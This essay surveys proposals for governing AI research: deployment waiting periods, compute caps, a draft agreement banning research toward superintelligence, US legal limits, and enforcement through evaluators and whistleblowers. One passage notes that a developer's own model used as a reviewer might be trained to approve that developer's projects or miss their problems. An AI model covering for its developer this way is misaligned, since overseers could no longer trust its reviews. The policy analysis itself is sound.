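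These studies compare finished models, so a regulator can't use them to predict what a particular experiment will do. A safety problem can also be important even when the correlation is high. Users benefit when larger models give fewer false answers, even if nobody was working on safety. But before-and-after tests could help an auditor. If a company's "alignment" project produced a large jump in programming ability, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the project was for.

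### Three designs

Amodei's waiting period restricts what a company may do with its newest model, but capabilities researchers can keep using the previous one. If a reviewer wrongly classes a safety project as capabilities research, the team loses the newest model's help for two or three months but can continue its work. Inspectors can start with the company's records of who used the model and ask about doubtful cases.

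annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, would forbid any internal use of the model other than safety testing. The company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The wait, initially ten days and perhaps eventually 90, would run from that date. The hash lets the auditor check that the company later uses the same version it tested. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

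This rule would be easier to apply, because reviewers would only have to decide whether a task was a safety test. But it appears to rule out some work that Amodei would allow. An alignment researcher could test the new model for deception but could not use it to write software for another safety experiment.

A second design would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) favours this approach on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Inspectors would count chip time, much as they would under a compute threshold, and would not have to judge each experiment. They would still have to separate research from serving customers, even though a model that writes thousands of answers for use in training does much the same computation as one that answers thousands of customers.

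A cap also makes safety teams compete for chips. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research, 10,000 of them for safety, and a law limits it to 50,000. If it cuts every team equally, the safety team keeps 5,000. If the law exempts safety research, the team can keep all 10,000, but the company can get round the cap by relabelling capabilities projects as safety research. A fixed allowance of 10,000 chips for safety on top of the cap would protect the team while limiting how much the company could gain by relabelling.

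According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei is open to such caps but prefers a rule that blocks the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards improve. Such a rule would reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a simple cap gives careful and careless companies the same allowance. But officials would have to decide when a model was safe enough, which could be even harder than classifying research.

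### Banning some research altogether

The strictest design is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This non-profit considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

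Limiting computation would not be enough, they argue, because better methods let developers do more with less. At their estimate of a threefold improvement each year, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years and fall below the approval line in the fifth. They would therefore restrict research that "would materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the agreement harder to verify. This covers:

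- training methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the computation they need
- ways of training models outside monitored sites
- better AI chips and ways of making them

Governments would have to monitor some of this research and ban the rest, along with teaching, funding or publishing it. Research on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

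The definition of restricted research doesn't mention safety research. An alignment project is allowed, whatever its purpose, if it neither brings superintelligence closer nor undermines verification. Reviewers wouldn't need to judge a researcher's motives, but they would have to predict a project's effects, which would have been nearly impossible for the work on induction heads. *Article VIII*, in a version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let an international office interpret and change the boundaries. Researchers could ask the office for a ruling, much as Bernstein asked the State Department about Snuffle.

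Reviewers would find medium-sized training runs easier to check. *Article IV* of the same version requires developers to hand over all their training code and an estimate of the computation before they start. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that the run used only methods on an approved list. An inspector can recognise a listed method in code far more easily than a researcher's purpose, and an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. But a new way of training a model to be honest would also be unfamiliar, so safety researchers would have to wait for officials to add it to the list. Many experiments would be too small for this check, since a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10²² operations only after reading about 240 billion tokens.

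A cap on computation would treat all the projects below alike unless it exempted safety work. The other two designs would probably treat them as follows:

| Project | Could the newest model help during Amodei's waiting period? | Would the draft agreement allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using human feedback to make a chatbot more honest | Probably, if that is the main effect | Yes, unless a new method greatly improves general abilities |
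| Studying how a model copies patterns | Yes | Probably |
| Testing a model's hacking ability | Yes | Yes |
| Using the same test to train a better hacker | No | Yes, if the run is small enough and uses approved methods |
| Removing weapons information from training data | Yes | Probably |
| Removing low-quality text to improve the next model | No | Depends on how much it improves the model |

The two designs differ most in how they treat familiar methods. Amodei's proposal would stop the newest model from helping with ordinary capabilities research, while the draft agreement focuses more on new methods and large training runs.

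### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland used it to estimate how long each waiting period would postpone two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
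|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These numbers come from a model, and the two analyses aren't independent evidence because both rely on the same group's work. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he also generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

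The delay can be longer than the waiting period because the company has to wait again after each new model. The delay is still fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

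Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. None of these estimates comes close to a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates more simply that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop development instead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

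A longer wait would give safety researchers more time with the new model, but it would give companies more reason to disguise capabilities research. A company probably wouldn't lie to avoid losing a new model's help for 14 days, but it might if the wait were nine months and competitors were close behind.

### Too much code and too few judges

Reviewers would have a lot of code to check. Scher and colleagues noted that by late 2025 some large technology companies were saying AI wrote a substantial share of their code. If AI lets each engineer produce ten times as much code, a reviewer who once kept up with ten engineers will keep up with only one.

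Companies or regulators might therefore want AI models to do the first review. A model could probably recognise a plan to speed up training, even if it couldn't tell whether the plan was any good. It would have more trouble with a project like the induction-head study, because it would have to predict what other researchers might later do with the results.

People should therefore make the final decision in difficult cases. Experts may disagree about those cases too, so researchers would need a way to appeal.

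AI reviewers might be better used to pick out records for people to examine. They could look for projects whose stated purpose doesn't match their experiments, such as an "honesty" project that mostly measures programming speed. A developer's model should not review that developer's own projects, because it might miss the same problems the developer does or have been trained to approve them.

### What American law might allow

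In the United States, a rule on AI research would also have to survive constitutional challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines rules that require approval for models and rules that classify research as secret. Scher helped write the draft agreement, so he had little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles to restricting research.

They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Requiring approval to release a model might still count as a prior restraint, but they expect courts to allow it if developers have the kind of procedural protections that the encryption rules lacked. Classifying research would be much harder to justify, especially if it was academic. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which it never claimed Snuffle posed. It might be able to show this for a method that let anyone build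 a dangerous model at home, but would have much more trouble doing so for an interpretability paper that might one day lead to a better architecture.

The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if the government didn't help produce it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never settled the question.

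Scientists can also keep results secret voluntarily, which avoids the constitutional problem. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and others began withholding nuclear research around the start of the Second World War. One unpublished result indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a mistake in their own measurements, ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could not get enough of. AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. But if they also keep safety methods secret, their competitors can't use them.

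Congress would probably have to pass a new law for either kind of rule, because courts expect clear authorisation before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher worry that even an agency with that authority would write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. They also advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to permission, since the government generally has to offer a fair procedure before taking that entitlement away.

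Under this analysis, waiting periods and caps would be far easier to defend in an American court than the draft agreement's ban on teaching and publishing some research. A cap limits the use of hardware, which Mark and Scher say the First Amendment does not protect, and a waiting period limits what a company does with its model. Researchers could still publish their ideas under either.

### Relabelling, secrecy and relocation

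The easiest way around any rule that exempts safety research is to relabel other work as safety research, and some companies may sincerely believe their labels. *The Checklist*, an older safety plan by an Anthropic researcher, begins its preparations with "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities", because safety researchers need access to frontier technology. That argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to describe almost any frontier training run as preparation for safety research, so a waiting period that allowed it would restrict very little.

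Embedded evaluators could often tell when a project's label was misleading. Under Amodei's September proposal, a team from outside the company would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. It would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Evaluators could read a project's plan, talk to the people who requested it and see which team used the results. They could also notice if the budget labeled "safety" rose sharply just as a new rule took effect.

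Without access to a company, outsiders depend largely on its own reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Johnson reports that by the end of November Anthropic had let in evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Lifland supports making such access compulsory. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants outside groups to measure how companies divide their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. This would provide the figures needed to enforce a cap or a waiting period.

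Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But when the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, he found that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. AI evaluators may face similar pressure to defer, especially if a company can choose them and end their access. A law could let a regulator appoint the evaluators and require them to report directly to the regulator.

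Employees may report a project that their company hides from its evaluators. Suppose everyone who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that someone reports it within a year is then about 63% for a project with 100 people and about 10% for a project with ten. Legal protection and a safe way to report could raise those chances considerably. Whistleblowers would also help in borderline cases, because they know what their managers said the work was for.

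The draft agreement also relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research. *Article IX* of the online version would put auditors inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". It would also allow officials to monitor where researchers live and work, including people in "adjacent areas". Alignment researchers would be obvious candidates for monitoring, since many of them understand how to build frontier models. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work would be a challenge for verification.

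One reason to monitor people is that a researcher can move abroad much more easily than a data centre can. A 60-day wait is unlikely to persuade a large company to leave the United States, but a ban on its main research might. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would try to get nearly every country to join and keep AI chips away from the rest. Evaluators and whistleblowers at an American company could do little about a laboratory that had never been under American law.

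Automation may also make secrecy easier. In September Amodei attributed the recent speed of AI progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If AI agents take over more of this work, a forbidden project will need fewer people, so fewer potential whistleblowers will know about it. Evaluators would then need complete records of what the agents were asked to do and what they did, because there might be very few people to interview.
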